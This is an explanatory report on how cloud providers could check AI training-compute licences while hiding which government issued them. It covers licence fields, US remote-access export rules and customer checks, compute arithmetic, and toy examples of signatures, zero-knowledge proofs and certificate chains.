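# Checking an AI Training Licence Without Learning Which Government Issued It

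## The licence, the parties and the basic tools

A training-compute licence is a government permission to use more than a stated amount of computing power ("compute") to train an AI model. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept that compute is only an indirect proxy for risk, but favour using it because a regulator can measure it and can step in before a dangerous model exists. The unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

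Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so a government could enforce licences by ordering those companies to refuse customers who don't have one. The cloud company would then have to tell a real licence from a fake. The ordinary check shows the company which government issued the licence, and the question here is whether it can check the licence without learning that.

The example used throughout is a buyer that holds a licence to train a model with up to 10^26 FLOP and asks a provider in another country for the compute. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a fair figure for a good 2023 chip in a large run, the job would take 30,000 chips a little over three months.

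The *issuing authority*, or issuer, is the public body that granted and signed the licence. It knows a great deal about the project because the buyer had to describe the model to get permission, and it has reason to keep that information from a foreign company. It is less clear whether the issuer minds the provider learning its name.

The *buyer* is the organisation that holds the licence and rents the compute. It knows who licensed it and what it plans to train, and would like the provider to learn as little of this as possible. The issuer's name can reveal information about the buyer. *Differential Trust* (2026), a paper on digital credentials, gives the example of a credential from a local government, which may expose where its holder lives. A licence from a small country's regulator would likewise point to that country, and if the regulator had licensed only two firms, the provider would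 know the buyer was one of them.

The *provider* is the cloud company that rents out the compute and must check the licence. It knows its own chips, what each account uses and who pays the bill. It would rather not share its spare capacity or its customer list with a foreign regulator. It needs to learn from the buyer that the licence comes from an authority whose licences it must honour, belongs to this buyer, covers a run of this size and is still in force. Rules on remote access to compute may also separately require the provider to identify the buyer, which could undo much of the benefit of hiding the issuer.

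### What a licence would contain

The fullest description of such a licence is in *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to regulate AI models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 FLOP, counting both the main training and the later fine-tuning, would need a Training Authorization from a new federal agency before starting. The application has five parts:

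- a full specification of the model, including its architecture, its training data and where the developer intends to deploy it
- a timeline with the number of operations for each stage of training
- predictions of how capable the model will be at various points along the way
- the safety measures during training
- the security of the data centres involved.

A board of officials and independent experts checks the application and has powers of inspection. The authorisation it grants records the final model details, the approved timeline, a breakdown of total compute, and the data centres or compute providers the developer may use.

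The provider does not need most of the information in a licence. A cloud company can decide whether to rent out chips without seeing the architecture or the capability predictions, and the developer may regard both as trade secrets. So there is a case for showing the provider only part of a licence, even where nobody cares about hiding the issuer. The list of authorised providers does help the provider, which can check that it is on the list, but it also means that the issuer knows in advance where the buyer will train.

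Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a more mechanical scheme called offline licensing. A national regulator or treaty body sets a FLOP quota and issues a licence that expires after a certain amount of use or time. The chip counts its operations, and once it has used up its quota, it shuts down or slows drastically until its operator obtains a new licence. The regulator can refuse renewal if, for example, someone has moved the chip to a prohibited country. The scheme works without an internet connection because the licence can arrive on physical media. They think a firmware version could be ready within a year, though a well-resourced operator might tamper with it. They also name forgery as a key risk and call for secure key management and licences that a chip can verify cryptographically.

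These licences go to whoever operates the hardware, which in the running example is the provider, so offline licensing alone would not tell the provider anything about its customer. A plan for know-your-customer checks by the same authors comes closer. Cloud companies would verify the identity and stated project of anyone wanting compute above a threshold, and only approved users would get enough to train a frontier model. But the provider would log all usage against the customer's identity, which would leave the customer almost no privacy.

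Putting the two proposals together, the licence in the running example has these fields:

- **Holder:** the buyer, identified by name or by a cryptographic key that only the buyer can use.
- **Ceiling:** 10^26 FLOP in total, fine-tuning included.
- **Expiry:** a date after which the provider must refuse it. In *Certified Safe* the approved timeline does some of this work.
- **Conditions:** for instance, that training takes place only in data centres with a given level of security.
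- **Signature:** the issuer's mark that the rest is genuine.

In *Certified Safe*, a developer needs permission only for training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The running example instead treats 10^26 FLOP as the most that the licence allows, so it assumes that developers need a licence above some lower threshold, perhaps 10^25 FLOP.

### Does any government require one?

No state appears to require a training-compute licence today. The clearest case is the United States, where President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and cybersecurity set up a voluntary framework. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points to a clause under which the relevant section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models.

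California, New York and Illinois regulate models above the same 10^26 FLOP threshold, but none of them requires developers to get permission before training. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three states require transparency reports, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and Illinois adds a yearly audit by an outside firm. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and also imposes duties on developers without requiring a licence to train. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP so far, so a licensing scheme set at that level would start with very few holders, though Mondaq cites projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

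The US government does exercise some control over model releases. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, notes that the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to withdraw two Anthropic models from public use, and that the administration later cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for broad release. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but it attributes the description "de facto licensing" to experts across the political spectrum. The description seems reasonable, but it concerns finished models. A cloud company asked to rent out chips for training would have no document to check.

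Of several bills that would go further, the nearest to a training licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. It would require companies to get government authorisation to develop qualifying advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that 10^25 operations would trigger the bill's initial pause. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence could adjust as the technology advances. In November both the House and Senate versions were still in committee.

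Among the other proposals before Congress, the MONITOR Act would require approval before release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The draft SAFE AI Act would let a federal body set bounds on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is such an input, so this bill could in principle lead to ceilings like the one in the running example. Neither bill was law in early December 2026. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says legislation will be hard to pass in the new Congress, with a president who dislikes anything that might hinder the industry.

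Even if one of these bills passed, it would create a single American issuer, so everyone would already know which government had issued a licence. The problem arises only when several governments issue licences and agree that their cloud companies will honour one another's, which is at least two political steps away.

### The cryptographic tools

**Public and private keys.** A key pair is two linked pieces of data. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used system, the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. They are linked because 33 = 3 × 11, and 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can work out the private key. Real keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

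**Digital signature.** In this example, the number 4 stands for the text of the licence. The issuer raises it to the power of its private key, 4^7 = 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The provider raises 16 to the power in the public key, 16^3 = 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the licence. If the buyer had changed the licence to 5, the check would have failed, and without the private key the buyer could not produce a signature that matched the altered licence.

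This is enough to stop forgery. It is also where the leak occurs, because the provider must know which public key to use, and that key belongs to one particular government. (How the provider comes to trust the key in the first place is the job of a certificate chain.)

A signature is only as secure as the mathematics it relies on. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, after disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone designing a licensing system now should expect to replace its keys and perhaps its algorithms.

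**Hash.** A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, the standard one, turns "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 beginning 185f8db3. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint. Issuers sign a document's fingerprint instead of its whole text. The 4 in the signature example represents such a fingerprint.

A **commitment** fixes a value now and keeps it secret until the sender chooses to reveal it, like a sealed envelope. Suppose the buyer wants to commit to the name of its issuer, and there are five possible issuers. If the buyer sent only a hash of the name, the provider could hash all five names and look for the match. The buyer therefore hashes the name together with a long random number, which prevents the provider from testing its guesses. If the buyer later reveals the name and the random number,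 the provider can recompute the hash to check them. The buyer cannot switch to another name without finding two inputs with the same hash.

A **zero-knowledge proof** shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a buyer's secret is the number 8. Everyone knows that 2 raised to the secret power leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23 (2^8 = 256 = 11 × 23 + 3). The buyer wants to show that it knows the secret without disclosing it.

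1. The buyer picks a random number, 5, and sends the remainder of 2^5 on division by 23, which is 9.
2. The provider replies with a random challenge between 0 and 10, in this case 7.
3. The buyer computes 5 + 7 × 8 = 61. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when one keeps only remainders on division by 23, so it can subtract 55, and it sends 6.
4. The provider checks that 2^6 and 9 × 3^7 leave the same remainder on division by 23. Both leave 18.

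An impostor who did not know the secret could prepare a good answer to at most one challenge, and would get through one time in 11. With numbers of realistic size, the chance is negligible. The provider learns nothing about the 8 from the exchange, because it could have written the whole exchange without the buyer's help, by choosing the 7 and the 6 first and then solving for the 9.

That proof covers a single secret number. Larger systems can prove longer statements, for example that the buyer holds a licence with a ceiling of at least 10^26 FLOP and a valid signature from one of the authorities on the provider's list. With such a proof, the buyer would not have to reveal which public key verifies the signature.

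### What researchers have published

Cryptographers call this property *issuer hiding*. The check shows that the issuer is on the list of acceptable ones, but not which one it is. They developed it for credentials, which are signed digital statements about their holders. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) explains it with a credential that any one of several EU countries could have issued, and adds that when someone presents several credentials at once, the combination of issuers alone may reveal a lot. A short survey in *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025) cites seven works that achieve the property in different ways, none of them for compute.

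No published design seems to apply issuer hiding to compute licences. The cryptography and the compute-governance proposals come from separate literatures, and the combination is this report's own.

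## What cloud providers must already find out about buyers

No provider has to check a training-compute licence today, but some large rentals already need an export licence from the US government. To work out whether a rental needs one, the provider has to find out who its customer is and who owns that customer.

The main rule took effect on 19 November 2026, when *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) added section 744.24 to the US Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, issued the rule. Under a presidential order, the bureau now writes "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the rule refers to SI chips and SI models.

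### An export licence for renting out chips

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they apparently could rent them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces the gap to an October 2023 rule, which barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau but did not expressly mention renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also supported the view that renting was legal. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a 2009 opinion put computing capacity supplied through a grid or cloud outside the export regulations, and BIS reaffirmed this in 2014.

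Under the new rule, a supplier needs an export licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, compute above a set threshold to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) names China, Belarus, Iran and North Korea among these countries.

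Suppose a supplier wants to sell servers to a data centre in Norway whose customers are all European. It asks about the customers, finds no restricted company among them and ships the servers without a licence. The supplier must still warn the Norwegian operator that a later change of use could require one. A year later, the operator agrees to rent 5,000 of the servers' chips to a Chinese company. The chips stay where they are, but the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within Norway, so the operator must obtain the licence itself. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the duty falls on whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even an operator that had no part in importing it. Data centres abroad that belong to US companies are not exempt.

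This licence covers the supply of chips and compute. The supplier or the provider holds it, never the buyer, and it does not limit the size of model anyone may train. If the buyer in the running example were a Canadian company with Canadian owners, its provider could rent it the 30,000 chips without a licence under section 744.24. But a provider would need one to rent 5,000 chips to a Chinese weather service for forecasting, even if nobody trained a model on them.

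The one notable exception is for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that picks products for an online shopper. It applies only if the customer uses the compute exclusively for that purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to the bureau. So a provider that wants to use the exception needs to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

### What counts as knowledge

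A rule that applies only to suppliers who know of a prohibited use gives them a reason not to ask. The bureau has dealt with this in two ways. Its definition of "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day notes in *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). And if a foreign data centre will not or cannot give enough information to verify compliance, the supplier must treat this as a red flag. If the supplier goes ahead without resolving it, the bureau will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

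That presumption matters for any scheme to protect buyers' privacy. A provider that deliberately avoided learning who its customers were would be "unable" to answer its chip supplier's questions. It could get no new chips, or have to wait for an export licence that its supplier would not otherwise have needed.

In practice the supplier questions the data centre, and the data centre questions its customers. They need to establish:

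- where the customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters
- whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country owns or controls the customer, directly or indirectly
- whether the customer is reselling the compute, or is training or supplying models for a restricted company
- how much compute restricted companies can reach, including at other sites connected to this one.

The ownership question goes further than the test for needing a licence, which depends on headquarters. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that the bureau expects chip suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including those on ownership and control. At least part of the information therefore goes from the provider to a chip supplier, and from there it may reach the US government.

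The question about resale may be the hardest to answer. A start-up in Singapore could rent 2,000 chips in its own name, train a model on them and deliver the model to a company in Shanghai. The rule covers this arrangement even though the provider's customer is Singaporean. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers and operators that they may need to know who their customers' customers are, and warns that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask.

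The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt, but the exemption requires a monthly report to the bureau naming the parties to each transaction, their ultimate parents and any further end users. These reports also record ownership, but for hardware sales rather than for each rental.

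### How firm the rule is

Data centres that were already providing "significant" compute to restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. It is unclear exactly whom this covers. WilmerHale points out that the bureau doesn't define "significant" here or identify the prohibition that the licence would lift, though it seems to mean the same threshold.

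The bureau's legal authority is also open to question. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to cloud services, apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to regulate them. Congress has not enacted the bill, but the bureau has issued the rule anyway. It also maintains that some rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, and invites companies that broke the earlier rule to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls the bureau's claims about past deals "contestable". The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

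The details may change, because comments are open until 19 January 2027. Providers must comply in the meantime and are likely to build their customer checks around the current text.

The same rule formally repealed the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration issued the framework in January 2025, but the government never enforced it. It sorted countries into tiers, introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and controlled the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Without the tiers, a provider mainly has to establish whether a customer has ties to Macau or a D:5 country. If the customer comes from elsewhere, the specific country matters less. But the provider can hardly rule out Chinese ownership without finding out who the owners are.

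### Why a limit on speed is not a limit on training

The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance", or aggregate TPP. TPP measures how fast a chip can work. To calculate it, one takes the number of operations the chip can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group:

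12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

The running example assumed that each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, which for an H100 means a utilisation of about 40% of its peak speed. At that rate 758 chips together perform about 3.03 × 10^17 operations a second. To reach 10^26 FLOP they would need

10^26 ÷ (3.03 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or about ten and a half years. With 8-bit numbers an H100 works twice as fast, so the same chips could finish in a little over five years if utilisation stayed the same. Their TPP would not change, because the shorter numbers cancel out the higher speed.

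The export threshold is low compared with the size of a frontier training run. The 30,000 chips in the running example come to about 475 million TPP, roughly 40 times the threshold. WilmerHale makes a similar point by comparing the threshold with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let companies export more than twice as much in a low-volume order without a licence.

The more important difference is that TPP measures speed and a training-compute licence limits a total. TPP takes no account of how long the customer keeps the chips. The following rentals, all at 40% utilisation, show how far the two can diverge:

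| Rental | Aggregate TPP | Total FLOP | Above 12 million TPP? | Above 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s for 1 year | 11 million | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 700 H100s for 12 years | 11 million | 1.06 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 30,000 H100s for 1 day | 475 million | 1 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| 30,000 H100s for 100 days | 475 million | 1.04 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The third row is more realistic than the second, because nobody would spend twelve years training one model on old chips. If the customer were a restricted company, a single day's rental would require an export licence, even though it would use only 1% of the compute that the training licence in the running example allows.

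A provider can check a limit on computing speed much more easily than a limit on total computation. It can count the chips it has made available to a customer at any moment, whereas a limit on the total requires a running count that carries over from month to month and, if the buyer uses several providers, from one company to another.

The export rule counts chips in separate data centres together if the centres are "linked", meaning that they share resources and workloads as a single whole, including through digital links. An operator therefore cannot avoid the threshold by dividing one customer's chips between two connected buildings. As the law firms describe it, though, the rule does not add up rentals from unconnected providers, so a restricted company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of ten such providers without exceeding the threshold at any of them. The company would struggle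 to train one large model across unconnected sites, and if it connected them well enough to try, they might count as linked.

### Customer checks in other rules and bills

American rules also require some cloud companies in China to check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, changed how the bureau handles exports to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse such exports, and now reviews them case by case. One condition is that the final recipient must use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s must therefore screen the people who rent them and satisfy an American regulator that it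 does so.

The November rule concerns data centres abroad. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a customer identification programme for American cloud providers, which would have applied wherever their foreign customers rented computing power. Providers would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, source of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and identify the people who ultimately owned the account. They would also have had to report foreign customers who were training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

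The department does not appear to have issued a final version of the proposal. The duty to report AI training came from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The duty to identify customers rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which leaves the department some basis for reviving it without the reporting duty.

The Remote Access Security Act would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law by 18 November, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it. A lapse would not itself cancel the rule, but it would leave the bureau open to a court challenge.

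### The case for making providers check

The idea of using cloud companies this way predates these rules. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrowed it from banking, where firms must identify their clients and report suspicious ones. They proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out compute, but only above a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers. The government would adjust the threshold as the technology changed. Providers would keep records and report high-risk customers.

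Egan and Heim argued, in part, that renting out chips gives a government finer control than selling them. Once a chip has been exported, the government has little say over what its owner does with it, whereas a provider can limit how much compute a customer gets and cut off access at any time. They also hoped that the records would warn governments of sudden advances in AI, and thought that other countries would need similar schemes because customers could otherwise go elsewhere.

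The scheme depends on the provider finding out who is really behind an account. Banks have been checking this for decades and still open accounts for shell companies. A cloud company with a few dozen customers large enough to train a frontier model can identify those direct customers more easily. It is harder to find out who they are working for, as the example of the Singapore start-up shows.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) took the idea further by giving providers four roles: to secure AI systems and infrastructure, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and enforce the rules against those who break them. The paper bears on training licences because it examines how much a provider can verify without looking at a customer's data or code. It concludes that providers largely already have the information to work out what type of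 work a customer is doing, such as large-scale training or running a finished model, and how much compute the customer has used.

The provider can estimate the buyer's compute from the bill. In the running example, it has rented out 30,000 H100s for 96 days. At 16-bit precision, those chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in that time. If the provider assumes 40% utilisation, its estimate is about 10^26. The bill alone therefore leaves the total uncertain by a factor of about two and a half. To enforce a ceiling of exactly 10^26 FLOP, the provider would need to narrow this range with some measure of how busy the chips had been, such as their power use.

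The type of work is harder to infer. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, while a chatbot's load rises and falls with the number of people using it. These patterns are less reliable when a customer has a reason to hide a training run, because the customer could try to disguise them.

A provider could check much of a training-compute licence from its own records, without seeing the model. It wouldn't need to know who issued the licence, or even the buyer's nationality. But export rules require the provider to ask about the buyer's headquarters, parent companies and owners, and the answers often point to the likely issuer. A provider that knows its buyer's head office and owners are all in South Korea will assume that South Korea issued the licence, even if the licence check hides the issuer. The guess is less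 certain for a multinational that trains its models through a foreign subsidiary, or for a buyer that could have applied to more than one government.

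## Checking a licence with an ordinary certificate chain

A provider could check a training-compute licence with a certificate chain, just as web browsers check that a website is genuine. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named holder. The usual format is X.509. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008), known to engineers as RFC 5280, sets out the internet's rules for it.

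Suppose that Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom have agreed to honour one another's licences. The buyer has a South Korean licence and the provider is in France. The chain then has three levels:

1. A common body, which the five governments have set up, signs a certificate for each national authority's public key.
2. The South Korean authority signs the buyer's licence. The licence is itself a certificate. Besides the fields described earlier, it contains the buyer's public key and a start date.
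3. The buyer signs a random number that the provider has just sent it, called a challenge.

The provider needs only the common body's public key in advance. It has to get that key by some reliable route outside the chain, for example from the French government.

X.509 has no field for compute, but any group can define extra fields, called extensions. An issuer can mark an extension as critical, and software that doesn't recognise a critical extension must reject the certificate. The authorities should mark the compute ceiling as critical, because otherwise older software might ignore it and treat the licence as unlimited.

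The toy version of RSA from the first section can show the whole chain. Each signer raises a number to the power of its private key and keeps the remainder. The private keys are 7 for the common body, 27 for the authority and 43 for the buyer.

| Signer | Public key | What it signs | Signature | The provider's check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common body | (33, 3) | 4, the fingerprint of the authority's certificate | 16 | 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves 4 when divided by 33 |
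| South Korean authority | (55, 3) | 7, the fingerprint of the licence | 28 | 28^3 = 21,952, which leaves 7 when divided by 55 |
| Buyer | (85, 3) | 2, the challenge | 8 | 8^3 = 512, which leaves 2 when divided by 85 |

The provider starts with the key (33, 3). Once the first check passes, it can trust the key (55, 3) in the authority's certificate, and once the second passes, it can trust the key (85, 3) in the licence. It cannot do the second check without the South Korean authority's key.

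### The checks, one by one

The provider first confirms that the common body signed the authority's certificate. It then takes the authority's name and key from the certificate and uses the key to check the signature on the licence. The issuer named in the licence must also be the holder named in the certificate.

Both certificates must also be in date. The standard test covers only the time of the check. The run in the example takes 96 days, so a licence with 60 days left would pass on the first day but expire before the model was finished. The provider should therefore compare the expiry date with the end of the rental.

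Next, the check tests whether each signer was allowed to issue the certificate it signed. The authority's certificate has a mark that allows its key to sign other certificates. The buyer's licence has no such mark, so the check would fail if the buyer signed a licence for another company. The common body can also forbid an authority from appointing sub-authorities, or restrict it to licence holders whose registered names fall under its own country.

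The provider also checks the policy codes, which are numbers that identify the rules an issuer followed. One code might stand for permission to train a model and another for permission to run one, and the provider keeps a list of the codes it accepts. Cooper and colleagues let an application add its own requirements, and the obvious one here is that the run must fit under the ceiling. The run in the example just fits. But the provider can't tell from the certificate how much of the ceiling the buyer has already used with other providers.

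An authority may need to withdraw a licence early, perhaps because the buyer broke a condition or lost its private key. Traditionally, the authority publishes a signed list of the serial numbers of withdrawn certificates every hour, day or week, and the provider downloads the latest one. With a weekly list, a provider might keep honouring a withdrawn licence for up to seven days, in which the buyer could complete about 7% of its training run. Alternatively, the provider can query the authority's server about the single licence, which is faster but may reveal to the authority which cloud company its licensee is using. The later discussion of revocation covers more private methods. Either way, the provider has to repeat the check during the run. It also has to check that the common body has not revoked the authority's own certificate.

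Finally, the provider has to know that it is dealing with the buyer, because anyone who has seen the licence can copy it. The provider sends the challenge, and the buyer signs it with the private key that matches the public key in the licence. The signed message should include the provider's name. Otherwise a dishonest provider could ask a second provider for chips in the buyer's name, pass the second provider's challenge on to the buyer, and return the buyer's answer as its own.

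### Who would hold the root key

The common body's key is the root of the chain, and whoever holds it decides which governments can issue valid licences. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization, which is the closest thing to a candidate for holding this key. It would certify jurisdictions instead of firms or AI projects. To be certified, a jurisdiction would need rules that met an international minimum and the capacity to enforce them.

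National regulators would still issue the licences. In one version of the proposal, they would license AI firms, large models and data centres above a size threshold, such as 1,000 chips. A licensed data centre could not supply compute to an unlicensed firm or project. Trager and colleagues compare this with civil aviation, where an international organisation sets the standards for licences and national authorities issue them.

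A certificate chain would suit the proposal well, although the proposal itself doesn't involve signing keys. The organisation could certify South Korea by signing the South Korean authority's key, and decertify it by revoking that certificate. Revocation would invalidate every South Korean licence at once, including those for training runs already under way. Member states could also impose the proposal's own penalties, by refusing to import products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and refusing to export chips to those jurisdictions.

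Governments would argue over who controls a key with that much power. Trager and colleagues discuss weighted voting, permanent seats for some states and decisions by consensus, and note that consensus tends to favour powerful states in practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency guarantees board seats to the ten countries its previous board judged most advanced in nuclear technology. ICANN, the private organisation that coordinates internet domain names, has been effective, but many governments complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. Physical custody of the root key would be easier to settle than voting rights. The body would sign only a few certificates a year, so it could keep the key offline and require officials from several countries to be present whenever the key was used.

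The holder of the root key would never need to see a licence. This matters because states with leading AI companies worry that an international body could leak their secrets. Trager and colleagues report that countries are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to obtain nuclear technology, and they want domestic regulators to deal with AI companies partly to avoid such leaks.

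Governments could also do without a common body. Under *cross-certification*, each authority signs a certificate for each of the others' keys. The French provider would trust only the French authority's key, and the chain would include a French certificate for the South Korean authority's key. France could stop recognising South Korean licences at any time by revoking that certificate. Trager and colleagues suggest that a regime might have to begin with a few states, and cross-certification would suit a small group. Five authorities need 5 × 4 = 20 certificates, but twenty need 380.

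A *bridge* reduces the number of certificates needed. Each authority exchanges certificates with one central body, so five authorities need 10 and twenty need 40. The French provider's chain would run from the French authority to the bridge, then to the South Korean authority and then to the licence. No provider has to trust the bridge's key directly, so the bridge has less power than a root. But a government that wanted to exclude one member would have to write the exclusion into its certificate for the bridge. Otherwise, its providers would accept everyone the bridge accepted.

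Countries that recognise each other's licences also need some agreement on what each licence means. X.509 lets one authority declare another's policy code equivalent to its own, so France could treat a South Korean training licence as equal to a French one even if the two countries use different codes.

In the simplest arrangement, which has no root or bridge, the provider installs the public keys of all five authorities and starts each check from whichever key it needs. These keys are the accepted set. In all of these arrangements, the provider learns which authority signed the licence.

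### What the chain gives away

The French provider receives the South Korean authority's certificate as part of the chain, so it hardly needs to look for clues. The licence itself would be enough, because several of its fields point to the issuer:

- The issuer's name, which X.509 does not allow an authority to leave blank. It often includes the country.
- The authority key identifier, which helps software find the right key. It is usually a hash of the issuer's public key, so the provider can hash the five known keys and see which one matches.
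- The serial number, which has to be unique only among one issuer's certificates. If South Korea numbers its licences from 1 and the others use long random numbers, a licence numbered 14 must be South Korean.
- The policy codes, if each authority has its own.
- The address for checking revocation, which is likely to be on a government website.

The buyer can't black out these fields and show the rest. As *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* points out, authenticating with an ordinary certificate reveals everything in it. The signature covers the fingerprint of the whole document, and deleting a single word would change the fingerprint, so the signature would no longer match. Only the authority can leave something out, and it must do so before signing.

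Even if the South Korean authority removed every identifying detail from the licence, the provider could still learn who issued it by checking the signature. The authority could leave out its name, key identifier and revocation address, use a random serial number and adopt the same policy codes as everyone else. Standard tools would reject a licence without an issuer name, but the provider could write its own software and try the five possible keys in turn. With the toy numbers, it cubes the signature, 28, and gets 21,952. Dividing by 51, for another authority's key (51, 3), leaves a remainder of 22, which does not match the licence's fingerprint of 7. Dividing by 55, for the South Korean key (55, 3), leaves 7, so the provider knows that the South Korean authority issued the licence.

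The layout of a certificate can be a clue to who issued it. *What's in a Name?* (Ma, Mason and colleagues, 2021) used a system called Fides to work out which organisations control the certificate authorities on the web. It corrected the recorded operator of 241 authority certificates and added 651 that were missing from earlier records. Ma explains in a presentation of the work that the issuing software determines which fields a certificate contains and in what order, which gives the certificate a fingerprint that doesn't depend on names or values. Five licensing authorities would produce far fewer certificates than the web does, but a provider would need only a few to notice if just one authority put the conditions before the ceiling.

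If each authority has its own key and the provider checks the signature itself, editing the licence therefore can't hide the issuer. Governments could hide the issuer from the provider without new cryptography by having someone else check the signature, or by giving all the authorities the same key.

### A neutral body that re-signs licences

In the first approach, the buyer sends its licence to a neutral body, perhaps an agency that the five governments fund jointly. This body runs all the checks described above, including the challenge. It then writes and signs a new certificate with the same public key, ceiling, expiry date and conditions, but names itself as the issuer and includes a new serial number and the address of its own revocation list. The buyer shows the provider this certificate instead of the original.

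The provider learns only that one of the five authorities issued the licence, as long as the agency is careful about what it copies into the new certificate. If only South Korea grants licences for exactly 18 months, or imposes a condition that no other authority does, copying the expiry date or that condition would reveal the issuer. The agency would need a standard list of conditions and might have to round expiry dates down to the end of a quarter.

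The agency learns the issuer and the buyer of every licence it re-signs. It doesn't have to know which provider the buyer uses, as long as providers download its whole revocation list instead of asking about individual licences. Still, its files would become a register of large AI projects in five countries. Foreign intelligence services would want to read it, and a court in the host country might order the agency to hand it over. If the holder of the root key did the re-signing, the system would lose the advantage that the root body never sees a licence.

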